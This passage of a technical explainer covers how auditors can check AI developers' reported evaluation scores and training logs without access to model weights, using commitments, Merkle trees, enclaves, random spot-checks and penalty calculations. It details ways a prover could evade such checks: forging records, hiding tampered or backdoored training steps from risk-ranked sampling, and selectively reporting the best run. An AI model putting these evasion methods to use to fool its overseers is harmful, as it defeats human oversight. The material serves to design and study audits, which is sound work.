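# Checking AI measurements without full access: spot-checks, repeated certification tests and comparison of attestations

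## What is being checked, and what the verifier cannot see

AI developers publish measurements of their systems, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and training logs. Customers, regulators and sometimes other AI systems act on these measurements, but most of them cannot repeat the tests themselves. Developers keep a model's weights (the learned values that make up the model) secret because they are valuable, and test authors often keep their questions secret so that nobody can train models on them. Cryptographers, auditors and machine-learning researchers have been developing ways to check the reported measurements, at least in part, despite this secrecy.

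A *measurement* is a reported result together with the model, inputs, code and settings that produced it. The *prover* is the party that reports the measurement, usually the developer. The *verifier* checks it, and may be an auditor with some power to demand evidence or a *peer agent*, an AI agent that relies on another agent's reported result but has no authority over that agent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes assessment, which finds out what a system can do or what effects it has, from verification, which tries to confirm or refute a specific claim. It is much harder for an auditor to find out how dangerous a model is than to check whether a developer's reported 97% is true.

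### An invented case

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 97% of 2,000 harmful requests. The supporting file holds 2,000 records, each with a request, the model's reply and a verdict, and 1,940 of the verdicts read "refused". The model actually refused 1,900 times, or 95%, so 40 records describe a refusal that never happened. An auditor can send the model its own requests but does not have the weights.

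The model gave harmful help 100 times but the developer reports only 60, which changes the result by just two percentage points but leaves out two in five of the failures. The false records make up only 2% of the file, so an auditor who reads records at random will mostly read true ones.

### The parts of a measurement

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, split an evaluation into a model M, a source of inputs x, and a scoring rule φ that looks at an input and the model's output and returns a score. The reported number is then an average over n inputs:

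(1/n) · Σ φ(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

In the example, φ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. With n = 2,000, the reported sum is 1,940, but the true sum is 1,900.

The formula does not separately include code and settings, which matter a good deal in practice. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact model identifier, the sampling settings and the reasoning level, and specifies one attempt per question unless otherwise noted. The identifier ends in "preview", so a later release may be a different model. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) reports a score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Google computed the score itself, averaging over five runs and using an internal version of its own harness (the program that gives a model its tasks and tools). An outsider with full query access to the model would still lack that harness.

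Each part can be wrong by accident or by design. For the refusal test, some of the ways are these:

| Part | In the example | By error | On purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release that answered | An engineer tests last week's version | The developer tests a more cautious variant than the one it sells |
| Test inputs | The 2,000 requests | Some requests leaked into training data | The developer trains on the requests, or drops the hard ones |
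| Code | The program that sends requests and collects replies | A bug counts timeouts as refusals | The program slips in an extra instruction to refuse |
| Settings | System prompt, sampling, reasoning level, attempts | A default changes between runs | The developer picks the settings with the most refusals and omits the rest |
| Outputs | The 2,000 replies | The program cuts long replies short | Someone rewrites 40 replies |
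| Scoring | The rule that decides what counts as a refusal | A judge model takes a hedged answer for a refusal | The developer loosens the rule after reading the replies |
| Reported number | 1,940 out of 2,000 | Someone divides by the wrong total | The developer runs the test several times and reports the best run |

Leaked test inputs are the best documented of these problems. Removing the items flagged by *BenchChecker* (2026), a tool for finding contaminated items in bug-fixing benchmarks, lowered models' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits of a coding agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements nobody had given it, while its predecessor did so in none. A score inflated by leaked tests can accurately record what the model produced and still be a poor guide to what it can do on new tasks.

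Scoring causes quieter trouble. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, took one fixed set of results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, and computed the attack success rate under several documented readings of the rules. Under the published reading, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Under a second reading, which counts different cases and which Qin and Tong class as disputed, the figures were 32.0% and 19.7%, and the two models swapped places. Nobody had touched the outputs. (Claude 3.5 came first under both.)

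Refusals are open to the same dispute, since a reply can decline in its first sentence and half-answer in its third. Couteau and colleagues calculate that their checking protocol works only if the gap the auditor wants to detect is more than twice the average disagreement between the two parties' scorers. To tell 97% from 95%, the auditor and the developer must therefore disagree on fewer than one reply in a hundred. That is hard for human graders to achieve, which is a good reason to settle the scoring rule before anyone looks at a reply.

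Selective reporting is hard to detect because every individual record can be true. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a lab that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published only the top scorer. No check of that variant's records would have revealed the others.

Training records can be unreliable in similar ways. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists ways that a provider paid to fine-tune a model for a client might cheat: skipping training steps, swapping in a cheaper base model, forging files, tampering with individual updates, manipulating the random numbers, misstating the learning rate, or rewriting the training history afterwards.

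In the example, how hard it is to detect the 40 false records depends on which part of them is false. If the developer kept the real replies and changed only the verdicts, anyone who reads one of those records will see a harmful answer marked "refused". If the developer also rewrote the replies, each reply will match its verdict, and only someone who can run the model again has much chance of detecting the change.

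### What the verifier can reach

The literature sorts access into black, grey and white boxes, but papers use these labels differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses grey-box access to mean a partial view of the system's operation, such as its chain of thought or sampling probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs, prompts and tool-call traces without the weights. It is therefore safer to specify what the verifier has than to rely on the label.

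A verifier with **query access only** sends inputs and reads outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside parties often get no more than this, and get it at the developer's discretion. Query access is enough to estimate an average, such as a refusal rate. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to estimate how differently each of 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the auditing network was reasonably large, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internals added little because the quantity is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone.

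Queries are much worse at showing whether a particular answer is genuine. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who replies to a query with the model's answer to some other input, chosen so that the answer is reversed but about equally confident. An auditing network that saw only the yes-or-no answers had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a swapped answer as more suspicious than an honest one) of about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Neither more queries nor a bigger network helped. Giving the network the raw score behind each answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06. The 0.50 figure should not carry over to language models, because these were tiny models with five input features and a paragraph of text gives an auditor far more information than a yes or no. But the underlying problem probably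 does carry over, at least in part. A plausible output shows little about where it came from, and the auditor would more or less have to learn the model to spot the swap.

With queries alone, the example's auditor can measure how often whatever model answers today refuses the auditor's own requests. It cannot tell which of the 2,000 records are false. If it measures a 95% refusal rate, the developer can reply that the auditor's requests were harder or that the model has changed since.

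**Queries and sealed records.** Now the developer has also fixed its 2,000 records in a form it cannot change without detection, and will reveal the ones the auditor picks. The auditor can ask about the original test and use work the developer has already done. Couteau and colleagues show that an auditor checking an owner's claim to within a gap g needs on the order of 1/g evaluations, compared with 1/g² without the owner's help. For a gap of two percentage points, that is 50 evaluations instead of 2,500, ignoring constant factors. If the inputs come from a real population, the auditor still has to collect the larger number of them, but it runs and scores only the smaller number.

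All this depends on the records existing. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct the claims people had made with 124 evaluations from one frozen version of Inspect Evals, a large public collection. They had to stop on 110 of them for lack of evidence. Often the code was available and would run, but the original outputs or the judge's decisions were missing.

A verifier may instead receive the whole file (requests, code, replies, scoring rule) but not the weights or a live model to query. It can then re-score every reply and recalculate the final score, which would immediately expose 40 altered verdicts. It cannot confirm that the named model wrote those replies until someone who holds the weights runs the model again or supplies technical evidence that it ran. Developers have strong reasons to refuse to share the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*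 (2025) cites training costs in the tens of millions of dollars and, increasingly, national security.

Sometimes the verifier cannot see the test inputs. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can download the weights and run a private benchmark on its own machines, as Trask and colleagues point out. Everyone else, including the developer, then sees the score but not the questions. They can check whether the model does about as well on similar questions, but they cannot tell whether the hidden ones contain duplicates or wrong answer keys. Wrong keys do occur, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists human labelling mistakes among the known causes of bad scores.

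*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI safety institute, both with unreleased prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* mentions a 2024 forerunner that used only public material, GPT-2 and part of an open dataset. Neither side had anything confidential to protect in that test, whereas both did in the 2026 pilot. When neither party can inspect the other's contribution, the only things left to check are a trustworthy description of what ran and whatever result the two agreed to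 release.

### The tools

A *hash* is a short code computed from a piece of data by a public formula. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different hash. With a good formula, nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that have the same hash. If a developer publishes a file's hash and later swaps the file, anyone with the new file can detect the swap by computing its hash and comparing it with the published one.

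A *commitment* uses a hash to fix data without revealing it. It must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to different data (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A bare hash is not hiding when the data are easy to guess. If a record held only the word "refused" or "complied", anyone could hash both words and compare. Adding a *salt*, a long random number hashed together with the data, prevents this. Xia and colleagues use a fresh 256-bit salt for every training record. The verifier checks the *opening*, which consists of the record and its salt, by recomputing the hash.

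Xia and colleagues note that sealing a record with a commitment stops later edits but does not correct a record that was false from the start. *MemStrata* (2026), which reports benchmark results for an AI memory system, likewise acknowledges that its own hashes and signatures would not stop a malicious reporter from inventing a run, using known answers or picking favourable outcomes.

A *Merkle tree* lets one hash stand for many records. Take four records with commitments c1 to c4, and write H for the hash formula. The developer hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

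- a = H(c1, c2)
- b = H(c3, c4)
- root = H(a, b)

It publishes only the root. To open record 3, it reveals the record, its salt, c4 and a. The verifier computes c3 from the record and salt, then b from c3 and c4, then the root from a and b, and compares the result with the published root. The verifier learns nothing about the other three records. Opening one of the refusal test's 2,000 records would take at most 11 helper hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of records left. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, has the provider open randomly chosen stretches of a training run in this way.

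An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the machine's operator. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a signing key from them. The enclave encrypts its memory so that the operator cannot read the data inside. It also signs a hash of the software it has loaded, and this signed statement is called an *attestation*. The verifier compares the hash with a *reference value*, the hash of the software it expects. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design in which the hash also covers the model weights, the scoring rubric and the prompt template, and the agency that runs the evaluation publishes the approved values in advance. The guarantee holds only if the chip maker and the cloud operator do not collude and the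 software itself is safe. In the Gemini pilot, some of Google's code was closed to inspection, and Google's services both signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the set-up.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. The verifier relies on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. For AI, the useful statement has the form "the model I committed to, given this input, produces this output". Balan and colleagues note that a provider could prove this even to a customer who has only query access. Reuel and colleagues call the computation required a barrier to using such proofs on larger models. Even with faster computers, a proof that an evaluation ran correctly would not stop anyone from choosing convenient data or a convenient metric beforehand, as Couteau and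 colleagues point out.

### Three checks, three questions

A *spot-check* closely examines a random sample of the sealed records to check whether each was honestly produced. In the example, it succeeds only if the sample includes at least one of the 40 false records and the examination is good enough to detect it. A spot-check covers only records already made, so it can pass every record of an honest test on a cautious variant of the model while customers use a looser one.

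A *certification re-run* repeats the whole test, or a fresh version of it, to check whether the result holds. If the auditor's re-run gives 95%, the developer's number is in doubt, but the auditor does not yet know why the results differ. The records may have been false, the new requests may have been harder, or the model may have changed in between. Qin and Tong argue that a fresh run produces new evidence about a new question, so it cannot replace missing records of the old run. Its great advantage is that it needs no records from the developer.

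An *attestation comparison* uses two signed statements, typically one from the test and one from the system now in service, to check whether they describe the same system. Reuel and colleagues list that question among the field's open problems. It also matters for the other two checks, because a certificate of the kind Couteau and colleagues describe lapses as soon as the model, the inputs or the scoring rule changes.

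*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction for treaties between states, separating checks that models and outputs were produced as declared from checks that the declared models have the required properties. A state could pass either check and fail the other. The developer in the example is in a similar position. If it altered 40 records but didn't change the model, the attestations for the tested model and the one in service will still match.

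## Sealing the record and choosing which items to check

Suppose the auditor in the example has time to check 100 of the developer's 2,000 records. The check is useless if the developer can guess which 100 the auditor will choose, or can edit records after finding out. The order of events therefore matters as much as the number of records checked. If the developer has to seal the records before it can know which ones the auditor will check, a sample of 100 is more effective than one might expect.

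### The order of the stages

Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on the client's data. Each training step uses a small batch of examples to update the model's weights slightly. ReplayAudit's five stages can be applied to the refusal test with little change, although its records describe training steps rather than replies to harmful requests.

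The client and the provider first fix the specification. They publish hashes of the base model, settings and dataset, and the provider copies the specification's hash into every later record. If they left this until after training, the provider could present whatever it had done as the plan. When Xia and colleagues removed the specification's hash from the records, a provider could swap in another base model undetected. The two parties also agree on the sample size and sampling rule now, before either has a result to protect. For the refusal test, the specification would cover the model version, the 2,000 requests, the settings, the scoring rule and the number of times the developer will run the test.

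The provider then trains the model and commits to a record of each step. Each record holds hashes of the training state before and after the step, a hash of the batch, the reported loss (the model's error on that batch), the size of the update, and the hash of the previous commitment, which fixes the order of the records. Every five steps the provider also saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the training state. The checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, because a replay that started from the weights alone could diverge from an honest run. The provider has to record all this during training, which keeps overwriting the state. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the hashing and saving added less than 1% to the time per step. The arithmetic settings that make a replay match bit for bit slowed training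 far more, bringing the total overhead to between 13% and 50%, depending on the length of the training texts.

After the last step, the provider seals the file by publishing a single hash over all the commitments, together with the number of records and a hash of the final weights. The auditor acknowledges the seal and notes the time. The provider can then no longer reduce the number of false records in the file.

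The auditor draws the sample only after the file is sealed, using randomness from an outside source. Suppose the refusal test's developer could work out the sample from its own sealed file. It could change one salt, get a new root and a new sample, and repeat until the sample missed all 40 false records. A sample of 100 misses them about one time in eight, so this would take eight tries on average, each lasting a fraction of a second. ReplayAudit's design uses the first value published after the seal by drand, a public service that issues random numbers at regular intervals. The auditor hashes that value together with the sealed file's final hash to get the sample. The auditor acknowledges only one seal, so the provider cannot submit several and keep the one that gives the most favourable sample. Anyone can recompute the draw, so the auditor cannot choose which records to check without being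 detected.

In the last stage, the provider opens the nearest checkpoint before each chosen step, along with the batches and records in between. The auditor reruns the training from that checkpoint to the chosen step and compares the results. If the provider fails to open any of these items, that counts as a failure, because otherwise it could avoid detection by losing the records that would reveal cheating.

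Xia and colleagues tried this sequence on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps, although they drew the sample using the auditor's own random numbers instead of a public service. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51, and then drew ten steps to check. The auditor's program passed seven of them and stopped at step 35, where the record gave an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085. Although it stopped early, the audit took 145 seconds, a large fraction of the 363 seconds spent on training. Sampling saves the least time on short runs like this one, because the number of checks needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the length of the file.

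The reported test score must also be tied to the sealed records. Otherwise, the developer could seal accurate records of 1,900 refusals but report 1,940, and every record the auditor opened would be true. The easiest remedy is for the developer to commit to the verdicts separately and open all 2,000 so the auditor can count them, since one-word verdicts reveal no requests or replies. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for scientists who want a colleague to verify a training run, and acknowledges a similar gap. Its protocol does not yet require the sealed segments to form one run that ends at the submitted model, so a scientist could seal segments from one run and submit the model from another. *OVIG* closes this gap by using the end of each sealed segment as the start of the next, and by matching the two ends of the chain to the declared starting model and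 the delivered one.

### How many records to check

There are C(N, s) ways to choose s records out of N, all equally likely. If k of the records are false, C(N − k, s) of those choices contain no false record. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the sample includes at least one false record, is therefore

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

In the example, the first record drawn is true with probability 1,960/2,000, the second, if the first was true, with probability 1,959/1,999, and so on. Multiplying a hundred such fractions gives a 12.6% chance of missing every false record, so 100 checks find at least one with probability 87%. The table gives other cases for a file of 2,000.

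| Records checked | 40 false | 20 false | 2 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.0% | 39.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 87.4% | 64.3% | 9.8% |
| 143 | 95.0% | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 88.0% | 19.0% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 27.8% |

In the last column, the auditor has to check 1,553 of the 2,000 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one of two false ones. But two false records raise the refusal rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. One record can move the score by at most 1/N, where N is the number of records, so a developer who wants two extra percentage points has to falsify 2% of the file, whatever its size. In a file of 20,000 records, that means 400 false records, and the auditor would need 148 checks for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 143 in the file of 2,000.

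This reassurance holds only for averages, so sampling is unsuitable if one bad record matters. *OVIG* reports an attack in which a provider tampered with 100 of 10,000 training steps for each of ten chosen pictures. The image classifier mislabelled all ten as the attacker wanted, while its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. A provider can also do damage in a single stretch of training, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). Nguyen and colleagues calculate that their ten checks would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of finding one such stretch, depending on the length of the run.

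The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false record they examine. If they recognise only 70% of them, 100 checks have a 76% chance of catching at least one, instead of 87%, and reaching 95% takes about 205 checks instead of 143. Dividing the original number of checks by 0.7 gives nearly the right answer. But the misses may not be random. If the developer rewrote 20 of the 40 false replies to match their verdicts, an auditor who only reads the records will never catch those 20, and the table's middle column applies.

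An auditor can also reject honest records. Suppose two careful graders disagree about one reply in 200. An auditor who checks 100 records from an entirely honest file then has a 39% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The two sides need to agree beforehand on what happens after a mismatch, and a second look seems more sensible than an immediate verdict. Accepting any file in which, say, 95% of the sampled records hold up would be a mistake, because the developer's file is 98% true and would nearly always pass.

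*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes the same weakness in a different setting. A prover reports how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour and pays the people who supplied the data accordingly, so it can halve its bill by halving every score. A verifier who computes the average error on a sample of cases will get some moderate figure, but cannot tell whether an honest report would have had a lower error. In the paper's protocol, the verifier therefore also estimates the lowest error that any report of that kind could achieve, and compares the prover's error with it.

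Nguyen and colleagues tested the sampling arithmetic on small neural networks of up to 500,000 parameters. They divided each training run into 50-step segments. Their simulated forger stopped training early and, for each segment it skipped, committed the last genuine checkpoint again. The auditor replayed ten random segments. If a share f of the segments is fabricated, the forger's chance of passing should be at most (1 − f)^10, which is 35% when 10% of the segments are fake, 3% when 30% are, and 0.1% when 50% are. The measured pass rates across three kinds of network were 31–49%, 2–4% and 0%, respectively.

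Nguyen and colleagues traced why the 49% pass rate was well above the bound. Of the 45 forged runs in that group, 22 passed. In 21 of them, the ten draws missed every fabricated segment, which was bad luck, since the exact probability of this was 30% per run. In the other run, the auditor drew the segment in which the forger stopped training, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were real, so the replay differed from the record by less than the tolerance. The formula doesn't account for checks that fail to detect a false record. Ten checks are in any case too few against a forgery of this size, since an auditor needs 29 to catch 95% of runs that are one-tenth fake.

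In a training record, unlike a test record, the auditor can find a bad step without picking it, because a replay starts at a checkpoint and runs every step up to the chosen one. For one arrangement of five bad steps in a run of 200, Xia and colleagues calculate that ten steps drawn uniformly at random have a 23% chance of including a bad one, while the replays needed to check them have a 55% chance of passing through one.

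### Where to spend the checks

Uniform sampling gives every record the same chance of selection, so the probability of detecting false records does not depend on where they are. The developer therefore gains nothing by choosing where to hide them. An auditor should have a good reason before giving up this property.

Stratified sampling divides the records into groups and draws a set number from each. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 requests concern biological weapons. A uniform sample of 100 has a one-in-eight chance of missing all of them, the same as its chance of missing the 40 false records. An auditor who cares about the category can reserve some checks for it.

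Risk-guided sampling sends more checks to records that look suspicious. ReplayAudit combines it with uniform sampling. The auditor ranks the training steps by how unusual their reported loss changes and update sizes are, puts the top 15% in a high-risk group, and spends 80% of the checks there. The other 20% come at random from all the steps not yet chosen. If the high-risk group has H members, k_H of them false, and the auditor draws s_H from the group and s_R from the rest, the detection probability is

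1 − [C(H − k_H, s_H) / C(H, s_H)] × [C(N − s_H − k, s_R) / C(N − s_H, s_R)]

For the refusal test, this rule would take 80 checks from the 300 records ranked riskiest and 20 from the rest. If 24 of the 40 false records are among the 300, the auditor has a probability above 99.9% of finding at least one. If none are, the probability drops to 35%, far below the 87% of a uniform sample. A random ranking would put about six false records in the group, which is enough to give 90%. The ranking therefore only has to be no worse than chance, but a developer who knows the ranking rule will try to make it worse.

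Xia and colleagues measured how this affects the time an audit takes, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many checks would have a 90% chance of including a bad step, then timed complete audits of that size.

| Planted deviation | Bad steps in the high-risk group | Checks, uniform | Checks, risk-guided | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
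| Learning rate multiplied by four at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate multiplied by four at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, so a fourfold learning rate produces conspicuously large updates, which are usually ranked as high-risk. None of the skipped updates were placed in the high-risk group, and most of the checks were made on updates that had not been skipped.

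The savings are less well supported than they look. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using the positions of the planted deviations, which a real auditor would not know, and they timed every audit on the same honest run. The comparison also favors sampling, because their program handles each chosen step separately and often replays earlier ones. It replayed 395 steps to check all 100. At that rate, 37 uniform checks replay about 146 steps, which is more than the run contains. For a run this short, replaying everything once from start to finish would be better than using the uniform sample, although the 12-check audit would replay only about 47 steps.

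The more serious problem is that the prover writes the figures the ranking depends on. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reported values at the five tampered steps with smoother ones before sealing, the high-risk group contained none of those steps. The auditor then needed 92 checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. Nguyen and colleagues tested three anomaly detectors on forged runs that reuse genuine statistics. Each had at most a 56% chance of ranking a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one, where guessing gives 50%.

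It seems wise, then, to keep a substantial share of the checks uniform. Under ReplayAudit's 80–20 split, an auditor who makes four or fewer checks will, because of rounding, make them all in the high-risk group. Ranking records by something the developer did not write also helps. The refusal test's auditor could send the same requests to the live model and give priority to those the model now answers, although a developer willing to falsify records might also adjust the live model.

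### Proof-of-Learning and its critics

The first well-known scheme of this kind chose which items to check by risk alone. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) aimed to let a model's owner prove that it had done the work of training, for example in a dispute over a stolen model. The owner logs the weights at intervals, together with the order of the data, and a verifier repeats some of the logged steps. The paper argued that forging a log by running training backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much work as training honestly. To save effort, the verifier would check only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that forgeries contain unusually large ones.

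Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, showed that this rule hands the choice of sample to the prover. A forger does some honest training that produces large updates, keeps the fake updates small, and the verifier dutifully checks the honest part. They also built logs from made-up updates small enough to fit within the tolerance that the verifier allows for hardware noise. (How tight that tolerance can be is a question for the check itself.)

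Fang and colleagues also distinguished two things a log was supposed to establish. One is that the log is faithful, meaning that the recorded steps lead to the final weights. The other is that it is unique in practice, meaning that nobody who already has the final weights can construct another valid log with less computation than training takes. A replay tests only faithfulness. They could neither prove nor disprove the scheme's security on uniqueness, because it is an open problem in learning theory whether knowing the final weights makes it easier to find another sequence of training steps that leads to them. They recommended commitments as a way to establish who had a log first.

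Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, pursued a stricter goal in 2023, which was to verify exactly what data had gone into a model. A forger can easily produce a second valid log by declaring the finished weights to be the starting point and claiming no training steps or, with more effort, by crafting data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues block both attacks by computing the random seed from the dataset and deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from that seed. A forger who changes the data also changes the starting weights and the order, and cannot know what the weights will be when a given example comes up.

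Choi and colleagues also reduced the dependence on sampling. A model fits the data it has just seen unusually well for a while, so the verifier can test, with little computation, whether each checkpoint shows signs of the batch that supposedly produced it. The verifier applies this quick test to every segment and replays only a few, since replays take much more computation. The quick tests added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training run, and the full set of checks caught every attack published up to then, though Choi and colleagues did not claim it was provably secure. *OVIG* later tested a simplified version of the quick test on its own, and an attacker who stayed within its limits still changed 86% of the targeted predictions. Proof-of-Learning's comparison of weights also failed against this kind of attack when the replayed segments were long. At 2,000 steps per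 segment, on a language model with 4 billion parameters, the attacker always succeeded against that comparison and never against *OVIG*'s, which compares gradients (the directions in which the data push the weights) instead of weights.

By 2026 the usual design was to commit to the record first and then sample items to check. Xia and colleagues trace this design to VeriML, a 2021 system in which the prover commits to every training iteration and then supplies cryptographic proofs for a random selection of them. AFTUNE, from 2026, replays a sample of the computation and also uses enclaves.

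### Making cheating unprofitable

An 87% chance of detection leaves the developer a 13% chance of getting away with it. Whether that is good enough depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. Xia and colleagues give the simplest version of the calculation. Let P be the detection probability, G the gain if nobody notices, and Λ the penalty on detection. Cheating loses money on average when

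(1 − P) · G < P · Λ, or equivalently Λ / G > (1 − P) / P

For 40 false records and 100 checks, the right-hand side is 0.14, so if a passing score were worth $100 million to the developer, a penalty of a little over $14 million would be enough. With only two false records, the right-hand side rises to 9.3 and the penalty would have to exceed $925 million, though a gain of a tenth of a percentage point seems unlikely to be worth that much to anyone. In ReplayAudit's case of ten checks on 200 training steps, the right-hand side is 19 for one bad step, 3.4 for five and 1.45 for ten.

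*OVIG* builds its whole design around this inequality. The client accepts the provider's work by default, and a committee replays a random share of it. If any stretch fails, the provider loses both its fee and a deposit. The calculation includes two things that the simple version leaves out. A cheat saves on computing whether or not the committee catches it, and an honest provider sometimes fails by accident. With R for the fee, L for the deposit at stake, η for the chance that an honest provider fails, S for the saving on computation and V for any private benefit from undetected cheating, honesty pays better when

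(P − η) · (R + L) > S + (1 − P) · V

If P is no greater than η, a cheat is no more likely to fail than an honest provider, and no deposit can help.

For a fine-tuning job of a million steps, sealed in stretches of 2,000, *OVIG* gives the following trade-off.

| Share of stretches checked | Cost of the committee | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $256 |
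| 15% | $18.60 | $181 |

The deposit is roughly inversely proportional to the share checked, as expected if the provider cheats in only one stretch. Checking 5% takes 14.3% more computation than an unverified run. This overhead is small, and checking at that rate may well be all a client needs for routine outsourced work.

The calculation assumes that the prover is rational, weighing expected gains against expected losses, and that it can be made to pay. *OVIG* lists this among its assumptions, and Choi and colleagues assume a prover that lies only if it will probably escape detection. The assumption is doubtful for a refusal test. The private benefit V could include a product launch or a government contract worth far more than a deposit of a few hundred dollars. The engineer who alters the records may collect a bonus while the company pays the fine. A firm close to bankruptcy may gamble,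 and a state may not accept anyone's authority to fine it. Penalties also don't prevent honest mistakes, which the auditor can find only by checking. Nobody has yet measured deterrence in these systems. Xia and colleagues produced evidence that could justify a penalty, but set up no deposits to pay it from.

### What a sample cannot reach

No sample can expose selective reporting, such as running the refusal test on several versions of the model and sealing only the best file. This is a much simpler form of the uniqueness question, since anyone who runs a test twice has two faithful records.

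Luck alone would not get the developer to 97%. If the true refusal rate is 95%, random variation between runs of 2,000 requests has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, and the best of 20 runs would average about 95.9%. The larger danger is that the developer could search for the highest rate among models, system prompts or settings whose true rates differ.

SciCheck limits this with a public ledger. The scientist posts a full description of each run before training, and the ledger keeps every posted attempt and its verdict, including failures. But the scientist may explore freely before posting, without any record. An auditor of the refusal test could require the developer to announce each run in advance and seal them all, but would still have to trust that there were no others. Checking this would require accounting for the developer's computers. In their study of treaty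 verification, Baker and colleagues treat searching for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking what a party has declared, one that involves power meters, network monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. These methods may be realistic for training runs on thousands of chips, but a refusal test of 2,000 requests is far too small for them to detect.

Sampling also cannot detect a bad specification. Xia and colleagues included a case in which the agreed dataset was poisoned from the start. Their simulated audits detected it 0% of the time, which was the correct result because the provider had done exactly what the specification required. A refusal test made up of easy requests would pass for the same reason.

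The check works only if the draw stays secret until the record is sealed. A developer who knows which 100 records the auditor will open can put all 40 false ones among the other 1,900, which reduces the detection probability from 87% to zero. Even without a leak, a developer can predict the selection if the auditor always looks at the first and last 50 records.

A partial leak can arise from an effort to save storage. In SciCheck, the scientist seals the checkpoints of one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time, learns which of them the verifier wants, and deletes the rest. This cuts storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what would otherwise be needed. But the total number of checks is fixed in advance, so once all ten have been drawn, the scientist knows that the remaining epochs won't be checked and can safely fabricate them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding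 whether to check each segment independently, with a fixed probability, so that the scientist can't use past draws to predict later ones. In the refusal test, checking each record with a probability of 5% would find at least one of the 40 false ones 87.1% of the time, against 87.4% for a fixed sample of 100. The drawback is that the auditor no longer knows in advance exactly how many records it will have to check.

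## Checking a chosen item while the weights stay hidden

Once the auditor has drawn a sample, someone has to check each record in it. Suppose the sample includes record 1,312 of the refusal test. The developer opens the record, and the auditor reads a harmful request, the reply "I can't help with that" and the verdict "refused". The verdict fits the reply, but the developer may have written the reply itself instead of getting it from the model. Only rerunning the model could reveal this. The auditor can't rerun it without the weights, and a developer that reruns it alone can report any result it likes.

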